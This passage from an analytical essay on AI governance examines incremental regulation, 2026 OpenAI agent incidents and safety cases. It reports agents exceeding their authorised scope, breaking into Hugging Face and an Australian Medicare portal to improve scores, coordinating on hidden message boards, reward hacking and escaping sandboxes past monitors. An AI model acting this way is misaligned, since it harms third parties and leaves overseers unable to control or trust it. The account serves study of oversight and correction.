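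According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the legislators acted because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities they needed. Requiring companies to meet unfinished standards would have been of little use. The amendment also leaves the kind of gap Collingridge described. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally fall under the rules only if somebody significantly changes their design afterwards, so companies have longer to install systems that the Act may never cover.

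In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only gave itself more time. In her view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same complaint about the delay. Extra time helps only if people use it to finish the standards, train the officials or fix the rules.

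The same amendment shows that the EU can move faster on a narrow question. It banned systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force. Legislators could agree on what was wrong with such systems without waiting for a technical standard.

### Response times and deadlines

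Supporters of the process view need institutions that can notice a problem and respond before the technology has changed too much. How much is too much depends on the institution. If its methods still work after the task horizon has grown by a factor g, but not beyond that, it must respond within

D × log₂(g) months.

An institution that can cope with fourfold growth reaches its limit in eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 14 if it doubles every seven. The wait for audits in Illinois is too long in both cases, but the reports on internal use could come often enough. Progress that is gradual for a company that changes a model within days can be abrupt for a legislature.

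Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that most institutions have to keep up with the use of AI, not with what the best models can do. That is a good answer for employment but, as they accept, not for misuse. A developer trying to keep control of its own models has the least time, because the danger of losing control starts when it uses them internally.

Lawmakers could avoid some of the delay by tying a duty to a capability instead of a date. For example, a rule could require an audit before anyone uses a model that can do a month of research unaided. That rule would apply sooner if progress sped up and later if it slowed. The EU's new dates are fixed, which helps companies plan but prevents the rules from adjusting to progress. A capability rule needs a dependable test, though, and METR's difficulties above 16 hours show that the best models can exceed what a test can measure. Until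 there is a better test, a rule could combine a capability threshold with a latest date, in case nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Supporters of an end state need a deadline for reaching it. Nobody knows when a dangerous system will arrive, but even a rough probability can change which plan looks best. Suppose that each year, if nobody has built one yet, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will. A plan that takes 15 years and is certain to work if finished in time has a 21 percent chance of success. A plan that takes five years and works only half the time has a 30 percent chance, so it is the better plan.

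An interim agreement could reverse that ranking. If it kept the yearly risk close to zero for ten of the 15 years, the slower plan's chance would rise to 59 percent. Governments would have to adopt the agreement at once and keep to it throughout.

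## Does learning from deployment correct errors in time?

Supporters of iterative deployment count on people finding serious faults while they can still correct them. Even a developer that responds within days can be too late if the harm has already happened or if it fixes the wrong fault. Until recently, most of the evidence came from mild cases such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2026, OpenAI's models caused several worse failures. Company reports and parliamentary documents now show fairly precisely when people noticed some of these failures and how they responded.

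### When small steps are enough

In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom that small steps are enough only under three conditions. The results of present policy must be broadly satisfactory, because a policy with terrible results is still terrible after a slight improvement. The problem must stay much the same, or officials will have learned about one that no longer exists. The means of handling it must also stay much the same, or experience with the old means loses its value. *Assessing incrementalism* lists Dror among the early critics who worried that Lindblom was endorsing a conservative, piecemeal way of making policy.

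A city that resurfaces its roads a few streets at a time meets all three conditions, whereas AI developers meet them only partly. Lessons from one model are useful for the next because the two usually have a lot in common, but the length of task that the best agents can complete has been doubling every few months.

Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, humanity probably survives, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. Two well-known ways are a sudden jump in capability, which may mean that people have to get the first powerful system right, and deception, because a deceptive system may behave well while people are checking.

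Wentworth thinks hidden problems cause failure more reliably. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard, they will soon write programs that fail without an error message. He argues that training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. Some problems are visible only to people who know what to look for, and others take decades to appear, like the harm from leaded petrol. Wentworth doesn't list irreversible failures separately, but his argument depends on them, because people can recover from a hidden or sudden failure if they are still able to try again.

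His list is more convincing than his advice about where to concentrate. Trial and error works better in some fields than in others, because mistakes show up faster and more clearly. Researchers can sometimes turn a problem they can't test into one they can, and that work might save people in the situations that worry him.

For a single failure, the condition is simple. A correction comes in time if

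time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm.

Better monitoring shortens only the time to notice. A company that sees a problem at once can still spend weeks misunderstanding it.

### A failure caught inside the company

The best example of successful correction is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post results only to an internal channel, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions instead, got past the limits on outside access and posted its work on a public site.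 On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour because they were meant for models that work for shorter periods. Many of its controls also checked actions one at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something no user would approve.

OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions through long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it for the user to review. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

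The replays are weaker evidence than they sound, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same failures it had designed them for. It also acknowledged that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI itself made the "low severity" judgement, and applied it to a command that, if it hadn't timed out, would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine.

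Some effects also could not be reversed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Nobody was harmed, because the post only contained a better way to train a small language model. Withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or instructions for making something dangerous.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and concluded that iterative deployment had let it find and close gaps before widening access. The same day, its investigators linked its agents to a much worse failure.

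### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, to try to improve their scores. The break-in didn't improve them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

An internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when an agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents and some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call traced the alert to the message board but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The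 security team's repair happened to clear the message board, which the people leading the response didn't know about. By 8 July, when the repaired service was ready, agents had a new board and had reached the internet again. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned it already had. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count this in favour of resilience, since the victim's defences responded before the developer did.

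OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first signs and the break-in, and two weeks after the June alert. People noticed the signs in time but didn't understand them. In early July they repaired the damaged service but didn't change the behaviour that had damaged it.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, in a separate test, another OpenAI model used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. Fixing a fault therefore has to include removing what it left behind. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

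In their written reasoning, the agents often described openly what they were doing and sometimes questioned whether they had permission, so this was not a hidden failure in Wentworth's sense. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the evaluation continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

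The training that preceded the attack fits Wentworth's description better. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and that some received rewards for answers they obtained this way. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same reward whether the model cheated or solved the problem, so it can reinforce cheating. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also check the method and reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible.

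In this case testing was riskier than release, the reverse of what supporters of iterative deployment usually assume. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models could do without them. When it later tested a model with the normal ChatGPT setup and instructions, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Suppose that one unguarded run in 1,000 leads to a break-in. A test of 10,000 runs would then produce about ten. If the chance per run were 100 times lower, the same number of runs would still have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one. A developer that tests unguarded models must therefore contain those tests at least as carefully as its products.

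METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June, and only OpenAI has explained why nobody acted on them.

OpenAI also hadn't applied the lessons from the long-running model throughout the company. It had learned weeks earlier that persistent models look for ways around restrictions, and it was monitoring their work in ordinary internal use. But it still had no comparable monitoring in its cybersecurity evaluations, where one would most expect models to find workarounds. A company can thus analyze and fix a failure in one department while another department repeats it.

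### The August safeguards and what followed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its highest level of concern about cyberattacks.

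Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their network connections and began to monitor all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the people responsible can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

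A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitor first detects something. That would have been quick enough to limit much of the damage in July, when the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers one day and spread across several groups of servers the next. But the hour starts only when the monitor detects a concern, so the rule can't help with behaviour the monitor misses.

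OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. A developer that skipped monitoring could do more work with the same computing power, so competition makes this safeguard hard to keep up voluntarily. OpenAI has accepted this reduction so far, along with long delays to its research.

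The safeguards were tested in September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and said it had contained the incident. This was a recurrence, since a model had again reached the internet from a place that was supposed to have no access, but it was much smaller than the July incident.

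The public learned of the pause on 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions. One found access keys on a Department of Education site, though it gathered only public information. Another reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On the process view, such pauses are an ordinary part of success.

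OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found many faults that the work after July had missed. The company had kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the faults it found and resumed training on 1 October. It has decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

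Blocking internet access altogether is a larger step than repairing one fault after another, and probably a better one, because it can stop routes that nobody has found yet as well as the known ones. But it may teach developers less. A model trained without the internet will still have to use it safely once customers have access, and some problems may appear only then.

OpenAI presented the results of its break-out tests partly as good news. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding their activity from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times'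 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this correction before customers were exposed to the fault, but it had to give up a product launch, which is harder to keep doing than most of its other safety measures. Shelving a model also doesn't repair it, and after July it isn't safe to assume that an unreleased model is harmless.

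### Eighty-three days in Australia

The slowest correction came after a failure that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

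The delays are unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

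OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach after learning of it, and that delay had little to do with the difficulty of monitoring AI. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, when OpenAI's security staff already knew about the breach, but the subject didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said employees had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that Altman did not attend.

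OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old activity after the Hugging Face attack, so one failure helped it find another. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As a rough guide, suppose there were 100 incidents in 2 billion runs. That is one incident per 20 million runs, so a trial of a million runs would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. Testing will mostly miss failures this rare, so developers have to look for them during deployment and in old records.

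Reporting has become faster since. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies the people affected before it fully understands what happened. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports his statement that, in the week before the hearing, real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach of a government system within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days.

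### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases. OpenAI's August measures appear in the last column of the Hugging Face row because they were a response to failures.

| Failure | Time to detection | Who bore the harm | Reversible? | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model in internal use | Found during monitored use, before wider access | Mainly OpenAI | Mostly, but others had already used the public post | Only minor cases in the weeks after access resumed |
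| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days after the break-in, about 8 weeks after the first signs | Hugging Face, several other services and OpenAI | Partly: people can replace credentials but not recall copied data | Yes, on a smaller scale in September despite the August measures |
| Medicare breach | Up to 54 days, then 29 more before OpenAI told the agency | Services Australia | Mostly, as far as anyone knows | Yes, another Australian government system by early October |
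| Internet access in September | Soon enough to contain, by OpenAI's account | No serious harm reported | Apparently | OpenAI has since blocked internet access in frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before public release | OpenAI, through a lost launch | Yes | Not released |

Someone who trusts the process can read the table as a success. People eventually found each of these failures, none is known to have injured anyone, and each changed what OpenAI does. The company gave up training time, computing power, internet access and a product launch. It also searched for old failures that nobody outside the company had noticed and reported them, though late.

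A critic can answer that corrections kept coming late. OpenAI saw the warning signs of the Hugging Face attack weeks beforehand, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access before OpenAI knew whose agents they were. Most of the harm from the two worst delays fell on organisations that had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The early July repairs lasted less than a day, and the August repairs left faults in almost every remaining connection.

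The critic is right about the summer. The later record is better than the headlines suggest, because many of the incidents that became public in September had happened by August, before the later safeguards. Of the failures in the table, only the September one clearly came after the August measures, though the New South Wales breach probably did too. OpenAI noticed both faster than earlier failures and seems to have contained the September one before it did serious damage. The company has become quicker at correcting failures but can't yet reliably prevent them.

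That would be enough if the next failures were no worse. The agents that entered Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they had eight days before OpenAI noticed. With the same access, a system with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", but a warning is useful only if people survive the next failure. The 2026 record contains no irreversible catastrophe, so we can't tell from it how the process would handle one.

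Dror's conditions also look harder to meet now than a year ago. OpenAI wrote that the attack "should never have occurred", which suggests it did not consider the result broadly satisfactory. The problem has changed from single models that ignore an instruction to groups of agents that share discoveries. The means of handling it may change too. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, and its chief scientist has warned that that reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what advanced models intend. If that continues, a monitor that would have caught the July attack could miss the same behaviour in a later model.

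### Keeping failures visible

The known cases are also weak evidence about failures that nobody has found. Two teams could estimate how many there are by searching the same records independently. Suppose that OpenAI's monitors find 40 incidents, outside evaluators find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The evaluators have found half of the incidents that OpenAI found. If they also found about half of all incidents, the total is about 60, of which the two teams together found 50. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to see, as they would be if a model hid its actions, but it would still be better than assuming that the published list is complete.

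Outside evaluators could do this only if companies gave them the records, and companies now mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Australia's government intends to change that and has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The recommendations include a regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties, and compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Ministers will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its models from causing serious harm. The agent's access to Medicare data broke no existing law, and the prime minister called the breach minor.

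The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the law will change at least half a year after the breach, and probably later. Agencies also need to act faster. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia took more than three times that long to read OpenAI's email.

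Penalties could make matters worse if they led companies to stop looking for incidents. A developer that searches billions of old runs will find incidents that it must report, so it might keep no records to avoid being penalized. Wentworth's programmers hid errors for the same reason. The Australian plan partly deals with this by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. But companies can only report breaches they find, so the plan would work better if the regulator could also punish them for failing to keep records or search them.

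## Can safety cases give a process a standard to meet?

A company that searches its records and reports every breach still needs a way to decide whether it is safe to start the next training run. Many developers and researchers hope that safety cases will provide one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now write them for aircraft, cars and offshore installations too.

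Two papers did much to bring the method to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out ways to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest is to argue that the system is totally unable to cause one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so judging such a case requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

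### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Developers divide the top claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that gave no argument linking its evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. Tests can't support that claim without an explanation of why a model that fails at known attacks would also fail at unknown ones.

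Suppose a bank wants an AI model to write changes to its payment software. Each change must pass automatic checks and a human review before it goes live. The top claim in the bank's safety case is that, over the next six months, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will get an unapproved change into the live system. The claim applies to one exact version of the model, with a fixed set of tools, no internet access and no more than 20,000 tasks.

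The bank divides this into two smaller claims:

- the model tries to get round the gate in at most 1 task in 10,000
- the gate misses at most 1 such attempt in 2,000

The argument is that 20,000 tasks would then produce two attempts on average, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, so the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. For evidence, the bank can use the statistical rule of thumb that if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The bank therefore needs 30,000 test tasks in which the model never tries to get round the gate, and 6,000 staged attempts that the gate always stops. A limit of 1 in a million would require a thousand times as many staged attempts, or much better evidence about the model. The bank can't know how much testing is enough until it has chosen the limit.

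Several changes could invalidate the case:

| Change | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The test results describe a different model |
| The bank gives the model internet access | The staged attempts left out routes that the model can now use |
| The work grows to 100,000 tasks | The risk could be as high as 5 in 1,000 |
| The model learns to recognise tests | It may behave worse at work than it did in the tests |
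| Reviewers start to approve changes unread | The gate is weaker than the one the bank tested |

The bank would know at once that it had allowed internet access, but its reviewers could be careless for months before anybody noticed. A safety case can also be wrong from the start. When OpenAI let its staff use the long-running model, it saw failures that its tests hadn't covered. A case that relied on those tests would have been mistaken even though nobody had changed the system.

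### Keeping a safety case current

Engineers who build a railway signal to a precise specification can usually rely on its safety case until they change the design. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers can't do the same because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that uses another firm's model may not hear about an update. Developers also often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that a system is no worse than whatever people used before. That comparison is weak evidence if nobody showed that the older system was safe.

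The remedy is a dynamic safety case, which people revise as the evidence changes. The idea predates the present concern with frontier AI. Habli co-wrote a 2017 paper on using such cases throughout a system's life. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements. Developers would update the case after each round of testing, a government body or accredited outsider would check it, and a registry would keep every version so auditors could see what had changed.

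In the bank's case, the live indicator could be the number of attempts the gate stops. At the highest rate the bank has allowed for, it should see about one attempt every three months. The chance of seeing three in the first month at that rate is only about 1 in 200, so the bank could treat that as a trigger for suspending the model and reassessing the case. It could also let the case expire after six months even if nothing seemed wrong, because people may have found new ways round the gate by then. The trigger works because stopped attempts do no harm, whereas if the bank counted only successful ones, it would learn that its case was wrong only after losing money.

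OpenAI already uses parts of this. Its August rule for pausing runs after serious alerts, reported by Help Net Security, is a trigger of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has also promised to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and to revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six. The six-month review is therefore a backstop, and the reports will stay accurate only if someone notices changes between reviews.

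### The neglect of development

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in safety assurance, the field that produced safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In their reconstruction, the researchers argue that AI developers should write safety cases because these have worked in dangerous industries, and those industries have techniques that would help with AI. If the developers don't adopt the techniques, the record of those industries is no reason to trust the developers' safety cases.

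Feakins and colleagues find that work on AI safety cases mainly lacks attention to a system's whole life. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, and their argument covers a particular "deployment window". According to Feakins and colleagues, much of this work treats a system as safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers do test engines against bird strikes, but people trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to prevent accidents, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

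For AI, those decisions include what data to train on, which behaviour to reward and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might deal with a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The knowledge comes from training data too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some still get through, so the developer adds a method that makes the model reason about its safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more safeguards. The safety case records each step, so a reader can see what the developer tried and when.

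Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. They think careful organisations matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand. Events at OpenAI over the summer support this view, since staff saw warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue.

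The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's honesty, so AI developers have to rely more on tests of the finished system. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not transfer. But not knowing what effect a design decision will have is also a reason to record it, because otherwise nobody can trace a failure back to its cause.

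A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm what they have already decided. The term is associated with the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case. Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar complaint about AI. He thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect such evidence, from the start of development. That is a good answer to Greenblatt only if the developer writes the case while the design can still change.

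They judge how much risk to accept by a principle from British safety law, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever owns the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They present this as a way round the problem that existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so that even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else. But the principle doesn't remove the problem. If a $100 million safeguard lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save on average 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, at $12,500 each, which is not grossly disproportionate. A developer that applied the principle honestly would have to spend enormous sums, and might still be left with more risk than anyone should accept.

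### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one of these. The evidence that it fell short came from tests on stand-in tasks.

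Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment" but didn't say which teams would use the model, for what, or who would watch it. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail, so a mistake in some internal uses could affect much of the world.

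DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in the case either. It had written elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that society hasn't decided, so DeepMind has to state the scale of harm it means. They had to invent their own definition, and chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also hadn't published a risk assessment or a target for reducing the risk with the case, so the reviewers had access to neither. DeepMind may have had a target, but an outsider couldn't check whether the model met it.

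The reviewers then looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single change. Both undermine DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind supported with little more than an analogy with its own employees. But both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold, so the incidents don't show that a model could repeatedly deceive its supervisors.

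It was also unclear when the case would stop being valid. A model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so DeepMind will be trying to develop one of the abilities that the case relies on models not having. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that such a case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had published it only as research. The gaps are forgivable in research, but a company couldn't responsibly release a model based on this case.

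### OpenAI's proposal and the burden of proof

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI proposed making the safety argument earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

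The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and block a run if the model recognises tests too often. The automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also have models attack the test environments to find weaknesses, and store records of the agents' work where nobody can alter them.

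Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Affected runs would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers would track where they had used a model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if that model turned out to be misaligned.

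This answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because a developer would have to make its argument while it could still change the model. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training on text or the later use of the model. OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

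OpenAI's proposal also partly answers an objection from a member of MIRI, who had accused the company in 2025 of reversing the burden of proof. The MIRI author argued that if a company announces that it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, the company must show that its creation won't. OpenAI instead treated uncertainty as a reason to build and learn. The author compared this to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer and a 1997 Mobil advertisement that said science would probably know more about global warming within a decade.

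The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is here. If critics bear the burden, training continues until they can prove it is dangerous, whereas if the developer bears it, training stops until the developer can show it is safe enough. OpenAI's proposal puts the burden on the developer on paper, since a run can't continue without a case that the managers accept. But all the managers work for the company that wants the model, and the company presumably also rewards them in performance reviews for building good models.

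The MIRI author's argument also suggests that OpenAI couldn't currently write a safety case for its plan to use increasingly intelligent AI to work out how to align superintelligence. The safety case would have to argue that AI will be able to help enough before it can cause a catastrophe, and that developers will recognise both points when they reach them. The MIRI author says that nobody knows where these points are or how far apart they are. OpenAI has called the plan unproven, and expects to gather evidence for or against it as it builds stronger systems. The MIRI author thinks OpenAI shouldn't test the plan this way, because a bad result could kill everyone.

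OpenAI could fairly reply that it only needs to defend the next training run, not the whole plan at once. That is reasonable if each run is a small step and the developer really would stop when it couldn't make the case for the next one. The MIRI author's demand is also a problem, because no amount of testing can show that a system will never cause extinction, so a developer held to certainty could never build anything. Even if developers bear the burden of proof, people still have to agree on how much proof is enough.

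### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A safety case partly satisfies each side of the dispute about success because it includes both an end state and a continuing process. The end state is its limit on risk, and meeting that limit counts as success for one system in one use. But the case expires, and somebody has to renew it for as long as people use the system. A developer needs a fixed limit because it could otherwise keep revising the case until it was approved, and it needs to update the case because the system will soon differ from the one the case describes.

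Even if every safety case meets its standard, the combined risk can still be too high. Suppose that each safety case allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and that the world's developers rely on 40 separate cases in a year. The chance of a catastrophe that year could be nearly 4 percent. To keep the combined chance to 1 in 1,000, each case would have to meet a limit of about 1 in 40,000. Because yearly risks accumulate, the limit would also have to become stricter over time. No developer can work out its fair share of the total risk on its own.

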